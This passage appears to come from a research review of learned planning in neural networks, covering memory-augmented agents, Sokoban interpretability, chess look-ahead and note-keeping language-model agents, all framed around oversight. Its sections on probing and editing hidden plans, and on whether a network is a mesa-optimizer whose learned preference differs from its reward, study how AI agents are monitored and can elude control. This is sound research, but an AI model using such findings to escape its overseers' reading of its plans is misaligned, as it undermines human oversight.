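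Graves and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to make a plan, and they are probably right. The 17% baseline is weak, though, because it uses no information about the goal. A tougher comparison would give an identical probe the raw constraints and the starting board. If that probe also did well, the memory might hold only the goal, and the probe would be computing the move from it. This seems unlikely, because the probe is a linear classifier and the puzzle is complex. Graves and colleagues also did not change a row of memory to see whether the move changed, so they did not test whether the memory's contents influence the move.

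The decision is in external memory well before the agent acts on it, which is attractive for oversight. But to read it, the researchers had to train a probe on hundreds of episodes in which they already knew what the network had done. Since the letter was random, the memory presumably also held first moves for the goals that never came up. *Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016) compares the stored goals to subroutines, and the network runs whichever one the letter calls for. If one of ten stored plans is harmful, an overseer can't tell from its presence in memory whether the agent will ever carry it out.

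Later work extended the same design to explicit search. Tanneberg, Rueckert and Peters (2019), in *Learning Algorithmic Solutions to Symbolic Planning Tasks with a Neural Computer Architecture*, separated the part that decides what to do next, which has about 1,600 weights, from the parts that handle the puzzle, such as working out the position after a move. On Sokoban puzzles, the deciding part learned to build a search tree by trying moves, storing positions and backtracking from dead ends. It trained on searches of up to 15 computation steps, then solved a puzzle that needed 330,631.

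This depends on nearly perfect components. Tanneberg and colleagues point out that a component with 99% accuracy gets through 100 steps without error only 36.6% of the time. When the components are nearly perfect, though, a tester who has seen only 15-step searches has seen very little of what the agent can do.

### Learning with frozen weights

Wang and colleagues' 2016 agents had only a recurrent state for memory, but some of them learned a new task very quickly. In one bandit problem with eleven arms, one of the first ten paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh arm paid at most 1, but the amount identified the arm that paid 5. The agent had five pulls. A single pull paid 1.4 on average for one of the first ten arms chosen at random, and 0.55 for the eleventh. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm once and then took the 5 every time, for an average total of 20.55, compared with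 11 for searching through the first ten arms at random.

The agent needed only a fixed rule, which was to pull the eleventh arm and then the arm it indicated, because the informative arm was always the eleventh. Its behavior looks like planning because it gave up an immediate reward for information.

Another experiment copied a classic study in which monkeys learned which of two objects hid food. The agent had to choose between two unfamiliar images over a series of trials. The best agents guessed on the first trial and then chose correctly on every later one, even with images that had never appeared in training. Only 43% of the training runs with the best settings reached this level, although they differed only in their random starting point. A test of one trained agent is therefore weak evidence about another agent trained the same way.

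The inner procedure also reflects assumptions from its training. Agents trained on bandits whose two arms always had opposite odds did better than general-purpose agents on such bandits, and worse on bandits whose arms were independent. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), who propose that the prefrontal cortex learns in a similar way, trained a network's weights with a learning rate of 0.00005. With the weights frozen, the network's own effective learning rate was orders of magnitude higher, and it rose further when the odds were changing quickly. A developer who knows the training algorithm's settings therefore knows very little about how fast the trained agent will change its behaviour in use.

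### The two-step task

Neuroscientists designed the two-step task to distinguish planning from habit. In Wang and colleagues' version, the agent chooses between two actions. Action 1 leads to room A 75% of the time and to room B otherwise, and action 2 does the reverse. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. The better room changes from episode to episode, and the agent has ten trials per episode to find out which it is.

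The informative cases are the unlikely journeys. Suppose the agent picks action 2, lands in room A against the odds, and gets a reward. A simple habit learner credits action 2 and repeats it. An agent that uses its knowledge of the two actions credits room A and switches to action 1, which usually leads there. The switch is correct. After that one reward, the probability that A is the good room is 0.9, so action 1 will pay with probability

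$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66$$

and action 2 with probability 0.34. Researchers call the habit learner "model-free" and the planner "model-based", and they tell them apart by how often each repeats an action after each kind of journey and result.

Wang and colleagues' network showed the pure model-based pattern, even though a model-free algorithm had trained it. This doesn't prove that the network planned, although neuroscientists would normally count the pattern as evidence of planning. The links between actions and rooms stayed the same in every episode, so an agent could produce the pattern with a simple tally. The tally starts at zero, goes up by 1 whenever room A gives a reward or room B doesn't, and goes down by 1 otherwise. The agent picks action 1 if the tally is positive and action 2 if it is negative. Every trial is equally strong evidence about which room is good, so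 this rule makes the best possible choice each time. A perfect planner would make the same choices except in ties, which either agent could break either way, so no record of choices, however long, could show which kind of agent made them.

In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) had already described this problem. They simulated one agent that uses the place and result of the last trial as a cue for its next choice, and another that estimates which room is currently better and has a fixed habit for each case. Both looked like planners. In a simplified version of the task, a statistical artefact could make an ordinary habit learner look like one too. A corrected analysis removed the artefact, but the first two agents still looked like planners.

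They also found that planning brought no extra reward in the original version of the task, where the odds are closer together. The simulated planner was rewarded on 55.7% of trials and the habit learner on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) also found no benefit from planning in that version, so training on it would not favor planning. In Akam and colleagues' simplified version, the planner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the habit learner on 59.4%. Wang and colleagues also used a version designed so that knowledge of the task increases reward.

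Wang and colleagues suspected that their network worked without planning, by representing the situation well enough for simple learning to suffice. Later evidence supports them. Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained recurrent networks on the task and compared their exact choice probabilities with those of several models. A planner and an agent that tracks the better room both fitted well overall, but only the tracking agent matched the networks trial by trial, and longer training brought the networks closer to it. The study is a conference abstract and deserves less weight than a full paper, but its results fit the idea that practice turns what could have been planning into a habit.

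Researchers have since made the task harder to solve by habit. In the version from *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024), a signal shows when the links between actions and rooms reverse. Relying on the tally alone fails after a reversal, though an agent with enough practice could learn a separate habit for each signal. A more reliable test requires the agent to learn the links during deployment.

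### Episodic Planning Networks

Ritter and colleagues built such a test. The simpler version was a 4 × 4 grid of symbols, rearranged for each episode. The agent saw only the symbol at its current location and the symbol it had to reach. Each time it reached the goal, it got a new one on the same grid, and it had 100 steps to reach as many goals as it could.

Earlier agents with external memory explored the grid well while looking for one goal. When the next goal appeared, they performed as if they had forgotten the grid, although their records of it were still in memory. An overseer who read those records would have found accurate information that had almost no effect on the agents' behaviour.

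Ritter and colleagues suspected that the problem was how the earlier agents read from memory. Those agents retrieved some entries, added them together and passed the sum through a small network, which is a poor way to join several connections into a route. The replacement, the Episodic Planning Network, has a store that gains one entry per step, a planner that works on the entries, and a policy head that chooses the action.

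Before each action, the agent attaches the current goal to every entry in the store. The planner then applies self-attention, an operation in which each entry takes in information from all the others, with more weight on the relevant ones. It repeats this several times with the same weights:

$$B_{i+1} = f\bigl(B_i + \phi(B_i)\bigr)$$

$B_0$ is the set of stored entries with the goal attached, $\phi$ is the self-attention step, and $f$ is a small network that processes each entry separately. The planner uses the agent's current location only after the last repetition. Another small network combines the location with each processed entry, the planner keeps the largest value in each column, and the policy head turns the result into a probability for each action.

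Because the repeated step has no access to the agent's location, it can't work out a route from there. It has to compute something useful from any location, and the obvious candidate is the distance to the goal. A standard planning method called value iteration does this by starting at the goal and working outwards. For the laundry robot with the clothes in its arms, the calculation would go like this (a dash means that the method has no distance for that room yet):

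| Room | Start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility room (goal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Living room | – | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bedroom | – | – | – | 3 | 3 |
| Hall | – | – | – | 3 | 3 |
| Corridor | – | – | – | – | 4 |

After two updates, the robot in the bedroom can already choose correctly, because the living room has a distance and the corridor doesn't.

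Ritter and colleagues ran a more realistic test using street-level photographs from European cities. The agent saw a picture of where it was and another of where it had to go. It could turn left, turn right or move forward, and it had 200 steps per episode. Each neighbourhood had five intersections and about 380 possible pairs of start and goal, so the agent rarely got the same pair twice.

| Agent | External memory | Planner | Goals reached per episode | Steps per goal |
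|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No | No | 10.0 | 20 |
| Earlier memory agents (Merlin and MRA) | Yes | No | at most 14.5 | at least 13.8 |
| Episodic Planning Network | Yes | Yes | 28.7 | 7.0 |

These scores come from south-east Paris, which the agents had never visited. Ritter and colleagues call it a held-out city, but the training set included the other three quarters of Paris, so the agents had seen similar streets. The training curves also show the best run from a large search over settings, so a typical run would probably do worse.

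The agent needed fewer steps for each new goal, and after 10 to 15 goals it was taking shortest paths. In the last third of each episode it reached 88% (± 2%) of the score of an oracle, a program with the full map that always takes the shortest path. Its performance dropped only slightly on neighbourhoods with seven or nine intersections. The agent could not have learned these routes as habits in training, so these results are much stronger evidence of planning than those from the two-step task.

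The planner's output strengthens the case further. Ritter and colleagues froze a trained agent, replaced its policy head with a small network of the same size, and trained that network to estimate the distance from any location to any goal. They trained a separate network for each number of planner repetitions from one to six. With more repetitions, the estimates became accurate at longer distances, and on a map the accurate region spread outwards from the goal, much as in the laundry table. This continued up to six repetitions, although the planner had trained with four. Since the added network was always the same size, the improvement must have come from the planner's repetitions.

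More repetitions also improved the agent's navigation. It performed clearly worse with one repetition than with two or more. On the neighbourhoods it had trained on, its performance was close to its ceiling with two repetitions. On larger neighbourhoods, four repetitions improved on two by a wider margin. A developer could therefore make an agent like this plan better in use by giving it more computation, with the same weights and memory.

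The planner produces something like a distance for every place, and the agent's route follows from these distances one step at a time, so there is no list of candidate routes to inspect. The plan is implicit under Bush and colleagues' definition. An overseer could still use the distances to predict where the agent would go from any location, which may be more useful than one written route. The evidence for a planning-like calculation is strong, but Ritter and colleagues did not alter the distances inside the network to see whether the agent changed course.

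Memory alone raised the score from 10.0 to at most 14.5, and adding the planner roughly doubled that. This matters for oversight because anyone judging how much external memory increases an agent's abilities needs to know what the agent can do with the contents. Language models are built from repeated layers of attention over their input text, so they may already have something like the planner, and a memory store may supply the missing part. This is an inference from the design and needs testing on language models.

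Ritter and colleagues' curve also matters for testing such agents. A tester who clears the memory before every task will always see the agent on its first goal, when it is still exploring, while the owner will mostly see it after its fifteenth goal.

### Sequence models that improve in use

Later researchers replaced the specialised designs with transformers, the networks behind language models, which take in a long sequence and predict what comes next. For *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), Laskin and colleagues recorded the learning histories of ordinary reinforcement-learning agents, from their first attempts to competent play, and trained a transformer to predict the next action in them. With its weights frozen, the transformer then improved at new tasks from one episode to the next, and it needed less experience than the algorithm that had produced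 the histories.

The length of the history was crucial. A transformer given only a few recent steps learns to copy actions at a fixed level of skill, but one given several episodes can infer how the agent was improving and continue that improvement. Training on recordings can therefore produce an agent that learns during use, even if nobody rewards it for learning. A developer who reviews only the final, competent behaviour in the training data would not expect this.

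The Adaptive Agent Team at DeepMind used reinforcement learning again, on a far larger scale, in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). They trained a transformer with a long memory on a vast range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, continually choosing tasks at the edge of its ability. On new tasks with unfamiliar rules, the agent adapted about as quickly as human players. It experimented to discover how objects combined, then used what it had found. It could also learn from a demonstration.

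These results are behavioural, so they have the same weakness as those from the two-step task. An agent that tests a combination of objects may be comparing possible experiments, or it may have learned that trying untested combinations tends to be rewarded. The range of tasks makes a short list of habits an implausible explanation, but a rich set of general strategies could still explain the results. The difference between planning and learned strategies may not matter much for predicting what the agent can do. It matters more when the agent meets a situation in which its usual strategies are harmful, because only an agent that plans could foresee the harm.

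In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025), Son, Lee and Kim trained a transformer to predict both actions and their results, and used those predictions to simulate outcomes before each move. This improved on imitation alone with much less experience, and an overseer can look at the simulated outcomes. In *From Memories to Maps* (2025), Fang and Rajan trained a transformer on navigation tasks without an explicit planner. They found that it stored partly worked-out results alongside its memories and used them when choosing, a strategy that matched neither standard planning nor standard habit learning.

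Fang and Rajan's transformer and the agent in Graves and colleagues' block puzzle both do part of their choosing when they store something in memory. An overseer who examines only the moment of decision would miss that part.

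## Looking inside trained networks for plans

Researchers who study Sokoban read a plan out of a network, then change it to see whether the agent acts differently. Graves and colleagues and Ritter and colleagues did not take this second step. In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

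The agents in these studies have no external memory, so anything they plan is in their recurrent state.

### More time to think

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained the kind of network that nearly all the later Sokoban work examines. They gave it no planning algorithm and no model of the game, only rewards for placing boxes and solving puzzles and a small penalty for every step. The network, called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is a stack of recurrent layers that runs several times before each move. The version that worked best has three layers and three runs, or "ticks", per move. Each layer's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square.

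After a billion training steps, this network solved 99% of new puzzles of ordinary difficulty. An agent with a built-in component for simulating future moves solved 84%, and two networks whose structure copied planning algorithms solved 57% and 56%. When the general network was trained on puzzles with four boxes and tested on puzzles with seven, it lost only 3.5% of its performance.

Guez and colleagues then made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each puzzle. The board stayed the same, so the agent gained only time to compute. It solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty puzzles. A simpler recurrent network without the board-shaped memory did not improve. An agent following fixed habits should choose the same move however long it looks at the same board, so the result suggests that the trained agent was still calculating when it would normally have moved.

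"An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" defines planning by behaviour, and raises the question of whether a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly should count as planning. That definition is reasonable for someone who wants a strong Sokoban player, but an overseer needs to find out what the agent is about to do while there is still time to stop it.

### Guessing what a plan is made of

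Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent and guessed that its network represents a plan by recording two things for every square on the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct values depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers could label a board only after the episode was over.

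They tested the guess with linear probes. For one square, the probe takes the 32 numbers $g$ from one layer of the network's memory and computes a score for each possible answer $k$:

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

The probe's output is the answer with the highest score. The whole probe has 160 adjustable weights, far too few to compute a Sokoban route itself. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

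Plain accuracy would flatter any such probe, because the agent never visits most squares again and a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. The paper therefore reports F1, which combines precision $P$ (how often the probe is right when it gives a particular answer) with recall $R$ (how many of the true cases it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The probe on the second layer had a precision of 0.905 and a recall of 0.920 for boxes moving up, which gives an F1 of 0.913. The table averages F1 over the four directions and excludes "never". All the memory figures come from the second layer.

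| What the probe reads | Box directions | Agent directions |
|---|---|---|
| Network's memory, one square | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| The board itself, one square | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Network's memory, 3 × 3 squares | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| The board itself, 3 × 3 squares | 0.41 | 0.35 |

The board rows are the control that the block-puzzle experiment lacked. Widening the view to nine squares greatly improved the board probe but barely improved the memory probe, so the network seems to store the information about each square at that square.

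Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its next moves as an ordered list, such as left, left, up, right. They trained probes with 10,240 weights to predict the action one to ten steps ahead from a layer's entire memory. These probes did only slightly better than probes that read the board. The network evidently plans in terms of places, at least as far as linear probes can detect. A researcher who had tested only for a list of moves might have concluded that it had no plan.

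### Watching the plan and changing it

Drawing the probe's answers on the board as arrows makes the plan visible. The arrows mostly form connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grow at once, both forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one handmade puzzle, the arrows at first led from a box down through a corridor to a target. This short route would have failed because the box would have blocked the corridor, and the agent could not have got around it to push it further. Over the next few ticks, the arrows switched to a longer route that worked.

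This looks like evaluation, the hardest of Bush and colleagues' three requirements to demonstrate, but they picked the examples themselves and call the evidence suggestive. They also measured the effect of extra thinking time by making the agent stand still for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The arrows predicted what it went on to do with steadily increasing accuracy. During training, the arrows became readable over the same period that the agent began to benefit from thinking time.

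To test influence, they changed the plan. The vector $w_k$ that the probe uses to recognise an answer can also write that answer into memory:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers built puzzles with a short route and a long one, which the agent normally solved by the short route. They then added vectors to the agent's internal activations, representing "never" at squares along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size.

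| Route changed | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | From the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely. Disturbing the memory along the short route is apparently sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The probe vectors still did much better, and the decoded arrows moved to the long route along with the agent. In another set of 200 puzzles, the agent always failed without extra time to think. Writing a suitable arrow into its memory could replace that extra time, which is hard to explain if the arrows are only a by-product.

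### Fifty steps ahead, and walking in circles

Handmade puzzles are easy to interpret, but the agent may also be easy to steer on them. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on difficult puzzles from the standard collection. Their probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The median solution to an ordinary puzzle takes 30 steps, so the probe's predictions can cover most of what the agent will do.

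Changing the plan was harder here. Writing a new direction for a box into memory at a single step made the box go that way 49.3% of the time. Many failures occurred because the agent would not push a box somewhere it would get stuck. Trying all three alternative directions, and counting a success if any of them worked without an obvious dead end, raised the figure to 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the success rate was only 7.1%, or 20.7% on the more generous count. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Bush and colleagues, who wrote over several squares and repeated the change at every step.

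Taufeeque and colleagues also explained why the agent sometimes walks in a small circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward. They suspected that it was gaining time to compute, and several tests support this. Most circles begin within the first five steps of a puzzle. On hard puzzles, the decoded plan is worse at the start of a circle than at the same moment in other episodes (an F1 of 51% against 68%), and then improves faster. When the researchers forced the agent to wait for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also retrained the network with a "do nothing" action that had a smaller penalty than moving, and it replaced many of its circles with waiting.

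An observer who saw only the walking would probably have called it a fault. An overseer might even want to encourage this kind of delay before an irreversible push, since it gives them a chance to read the plan before the agent carries it out.

### Taking the network apart

A probe shows that information is present, but not how the network produces or uses it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went through the network's 96 memory channels by hand. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers viewed across the whole board. The researchers found that 59 of the channels are "path channels", which hold planned movements in a form that can be read without a probe. For example, a path channel might have high values on every square from which a box will move right.

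To test whether the network's 59 path channels store its plan between moves, researchers erased the channels' previous values at every step and let the network recompute them from the current board. This cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way cut it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover moves ten to fifty steps away. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. The network keeps the later move in a long-term channel until the earlier one is done, then transfers it to a short-term channel.

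The network builds its routes with kernels, which are small grids of weights that it applies at every square to update that square based on its neighbours.

1. Kernels that detect boxes and targets put a short piece of path beside each one.
2. Extension kernels lengthen each piece by a square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. They favour straight lines, and turn mainly when the straight way is blocked.
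3. Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels. The same extension kernels carry these values back along the path and erase it, which lets another path grow.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one is left. Taufeeque and colleagues call this winner-takes-all.

The researchers confirmed parts of this by altering the network. When they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, two equally good routes both stayed active and the network didn't settle on either. When they changed the negative values at a wall to positive ones, the network planned a route through the wall. The original network could not solve zig-zag puzzles larger than 15 × 15, because the signal faded along a long path. Multiplying the weights that maintain its memory by 1.2 let it solve them up to 25 × 25.

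They also found that the earlier probes, including their own, had given weight both to path channels and to channels that merely tended to vary with the plan. Writing to the path channels changed the agent's next action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. For boxes, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%, with overlapping error margins. The paper's general conclusion that probes find a predictive representation and not a causal one is therefore too strong for the box probe, which was the useful one.

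A probe that relies partly on a correlated channel is a concern for oversight because it will look excellent in tests but can give wrong readings when the correlation breaks, which is most likely in an unfamiliar situation.

### Whether it is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues state that their network settles whether agents of this kind can be mesa-optimizers. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues' conference slides on the work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, define a mesa-optimizer as an AI that optimizes a goal and was itself produced by an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues' definition is narrower because it also requires an internal search and an explicitly represented objective.

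The network searches quite well. It grows several partial routes at once, abandons those that run into walls and chooses between the rest. The 2024 paper had concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search, because its tests found no value attached to each plan. Later work found a mechanism that those tests missed. The researchers cannot explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, and they have shown that it searches for a box's route but not yet that it searches over complete solutions.

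It is less clear whether the network represents an objective. It certainly represents the positions of the targets, but it has no separate number for how good a route is. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strength of a path channel serves as this measure, since positive values spread from targets, negative values spread from obstacles and the network selects the strongest path. The same values would then encode both the plan and its score. The slides call this strength "sort of a value function".

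Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two partial routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, so by that standard the choice was a mistake that lost at least 0.6. The network had learned to prefer whichever plan formed soonest and most strongly. In ordinary puzzles that is the shorter route, because paths grow at a fixed rate and the shorter one joins up first.

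The claim holds under the slides' definition, but under Hubinger and colleagues' definition it holds only if a preference built into the way paths grow and compete counts as an explicitly represented objective, which seems a stretch. A sceptic could fairly call the network a learned route-finder, but it is a much better example than anything available in 2019. Its preference does differ from its reward, though harmlessly. The researchers exposed this difference by giving the network a memory state it would not have reached by itself, so testing it on more puzzles of the usual kind would probably have missed it.

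### Look-ahead in chess and in rhyme

Sokoban networks are small, and researchers built them partly for study. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for something similar in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Leela normally combines a network with a search program, but they studied the network alone, which has 109 million weights and picks a move in a single pass.

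"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" relies mainly on activation patching. This method runs the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, copies the internal numbers for one square from the altered run into the original, and measures how far the probability of the winning move falls. The largest effect came from the square where the player would move next, after the opponent's reply. Patching that square in the tenth layer had an average effect equivalent to cutting the winning move's probability from 50% to 13%. For the most sensitive unrelated square, the drop was equivalent to 50% to 37%. A probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

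Jenner and colleagues tested a chess network for look-ahead on puzzles chosen to favour finding it. From 900,000 puzzles they kept 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not, because they reasonably expected look-ahead to be easiest to find there. Their result shows that the network looks ahead in some positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that it processed positions up to seven moves ahead and considered more than one line of play, but how far it looked depended heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles that it describes as forgotten, to learn whether look-ahead had failed there or had worked but been overridden. It concludes that learned priors override the look-ahead. If so, an overseer could correctly read a good plan inside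 the network and still see it play a different move.

For language models, most of the evidence comes from rhyming couplets, where it helps to have the rhyme in mind before starting the second line. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Jack Lindsey published an influential case study of this in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that explanations of this type apply only to the prompts examined, whereas an account based on the weights covers every input.

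*What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes two things a model must do to plan a rhyme. In forward planning, a representation of the rhyme appears by the end of the first line. In backward planning, that representation shapes the words in the middle of the second line so that the rhyme fits. The paper reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion weights.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found less evidence that models prepare for the outcome they choose. In the larger Qwen-3 models it tested, with 8 to 14 billion weights, steering the internal features for a rhyme changed the rhyme the model produced, but the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't suit it any better. When the researchers kept those words and stopped steering, the models went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because the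 researchers had selected cases where the model originally rhymed successfully. The models seem to have chosen a rhyme without doing much to prepare for it, which falls short of a plan in Bush and colleagues' sense.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) applies the lesson of the Sokoban probes in its definitions. If a probe can read the coming rhyme at some place in the network, the paper calls that place only "planning-compatible". It calls the place a causally active planning site only if replacing its contents with those from a different rhyme redirects what the model writes.

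### Reading hidden plans as a form of oversight

The Sokoban work shows that an overseer can sometimes read a plan well before the agent carries it out, even when the agent can't write the plan in words. A developer could train a probe before release, use interventions to check that the agent acts on what the probe detects, and then run the probe on the deployed agent. The probe takes little compute, and with it a Sokoban overseer could stop a bad push dozens of moves before the agent makes it.

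Finding a plan with a probe depends on guessing what form the plan takes. In Sokoban the guess was fairly easy, because a plan is a route over a grid and the network's memory is laid out as the same grid. It is much less obvious what to look for in an agent that manages someone's email. If a probe finds nothing there, the agent may have no plan, or it may have one in a form nobody thought to test, so the result is only weak evidence that the agent isn't planning.

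The work also has to be redone for each separately trained copy of a network. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same general structure in four more networks trained from different starting points, but the number of path channels varied. Their automatic labelling method identified the box and agent channels with an F1 of only 73.7%. Even in the network they studied by hand, 21 channels have no label, and small changes to an obstacle sometimes alter the chosen route for reasons they can't identify.

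Size is the larger obstacle. The Sokoban network has about 1.28 million weights. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, has 124 million, and the largest Qwen-3 model in the rhyming tests has about 11,000 times as many as the Sokoban network. So far, explanations have covered less as networks have grown. They cover a nearly complete planning procedure in Sokoban, a few squares and connections in chess, and the choice of a single word in language models.

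Being able to edit an agent's plan does not amount to controlling the agent. In most cases, when Taufeeque and colleagues forced a poor plan on the Sokoban network and then stopped interfering, the network worked out a better plan and followed it. An overseer who deletes a harmful plan from an agent's recurrent state should likewise expect the agent to make a new one, since whatever produced the first is still in the weights.

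## Experiments on language-model agents that keep their own notes

Researchers had to guess the form of the Sokoban network's plan before they could read it, but a language-model agent on a long job usually writes its plan in ordinary text, in a file that anyone with access can open. It needs the file because its weights are frozen and its context window can't hold several days of work.

### One cycle of work

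Suppose a hotel asks an agent to let guests change their bookings online, which takes two or three days. The harness calls the model hundreds of times, and on each call the model takes in some text and produces a little more. The work goes in a cycle:

1. The harness opens a session and puts the hotel's standing instructions, the plan file and the latest progress notes into the context window.
2. The model reads these together with the task. On the second morning, it learns from the notes that the calendar page works and the payment tests failed overnight.
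3. The model revises the plan. The next step was going to be confirmation emails, and it moves the payment problem ahead of them.
4. The model acts by writing a command, such as one to rerun the payment tests. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the window.
5. The model records what it learned, perhaps in one line: refunds fail when a guest moves to a cheaper room.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the window is nearly full. The model then writes a summary, the harness clears most of the window, and work resumes from the summary and the files.

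The model's weights hold a lot of general knowledge about booking systems but never anything about the hotel, so each session starts with a handover note about the hotel's own system. *Externalization in LLM Agents* compares such notes to a shopping list, which doesn't enlarge the shopper's memory but lets them recognise the items instead of recalling them, which is easier.

The cycle also carries mistakes forward. Du describes a feedback loop in which the agent's decisions determine what it writes, and its notes shape its later decisions. If the model notes on the first night that refunds work, every later session will probably build on that note.

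### What the notes contain, and who writes them

| Record | Example from the hotel | Who decides what is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan file | Eleven steps, four of them ticked | The model, often in a format that the user or the harness sets |
| Progress notes | Refunds fail for cheaper rooms | The model, following instructions about what is worth noting |
| Summary of earlier context | One page covering the first six hours | The model writes it, and the harness usually decides when |
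| Searchable store | Every command and its result | The harness or the model adds entries, and a search rule picks which ones come back |
| Skill (a saved procedure) | How to test a change without touching real bookings | The user, the agent, or a separate process that reviews past runs |

A summary is the riskiest of these to rely on because it replaces the text it describes, so nobody can check it unless someone keeps the original transcript. A searchable store can keep everything, but the agent only sees the few entries a search returns. Du points out that the agent's latest input is often a poor search query. For example, to answer "Why did that crash?", the agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may share no words with the question.

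Skills can be text or working code. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves each successful routine as a program with a plain description, and combines these programs in later tasks. Microsoft is adding what it calls procedural memory to its agent service. According to Business Standard, the service analyses agents' past activity for successful patterns, inefficient routes and missing steps, and turns what it finds into procedures for later use. Microsoft reports an improvement of about 5% on its own evaluations. An overseer of such a system has to review procedures that neither the user nor the working agent chose to write.

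Researchers often borrow terms from psychology for these records. Episodic memory covers particular events, semantic memory covers general facts, and procedural memory covers know-how. If a user corrects the date format on three separate days, each correction is an episode, and the agent might infer from them the semantic fact that the user prefers the day before the month. Du considers inferring facts from episodes fragile and hard to validate, and several of the experiments below support this view.

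### The same tasks with and without notes

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, tested 20 models on ReScopeBench, a set of 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications. An agent works through 16 to 32 tasks in one application, starting a new conversation for each task. In one condition it keeps its notes, skills and searchable history from task to task, and in the other the harness clears them. Every model used the same harness, and ordinary programs scored the results from 0 to 100.

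The applications also change partway through without notice. For instance, a directory may move while the rules for using it stay the same. The last column gives the share of necessary corrections the agent had recorded after the first task affected by a change.

| Model | Score, notes cleared | Score, notes kept | Corrections recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.51 | 0.89 | 1.67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.09 | 14.96 | 12.91% |
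| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.07 | 62.48 | 29.05% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.55 | 66.23 | 17.50% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.84 | 73.97 | 24.73% |
| Kimi-K3 | 22.23 | 74.08 | 28.75% |

GPT-6.1 Sol scored three times as high with its notes as without them, using the same weights. The benchmark's design favours notes, because the researchers limited each agent's resources so that it couldn't rediscover everything for every task. The gap therefore shows how much notes can matter in unfamiliar surroundings, and it will be smaller in jobs where the agent can easily look things up again. The researchers also ran each condition only once per application.

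*Grounding Agent Memory (2026)* found a smaller but still large gain for an enterprise agent that runs queries to answer questions. The agent passed 39% of its tests without memory and 61% to 73% with it, depending on the type of memory. With memory, it also ran 3.0 to 5.6 queries per question instead of 8.8, at roughly half the cost. The notes replaced repeated exploration, as the laundry robot's record of hampers did.

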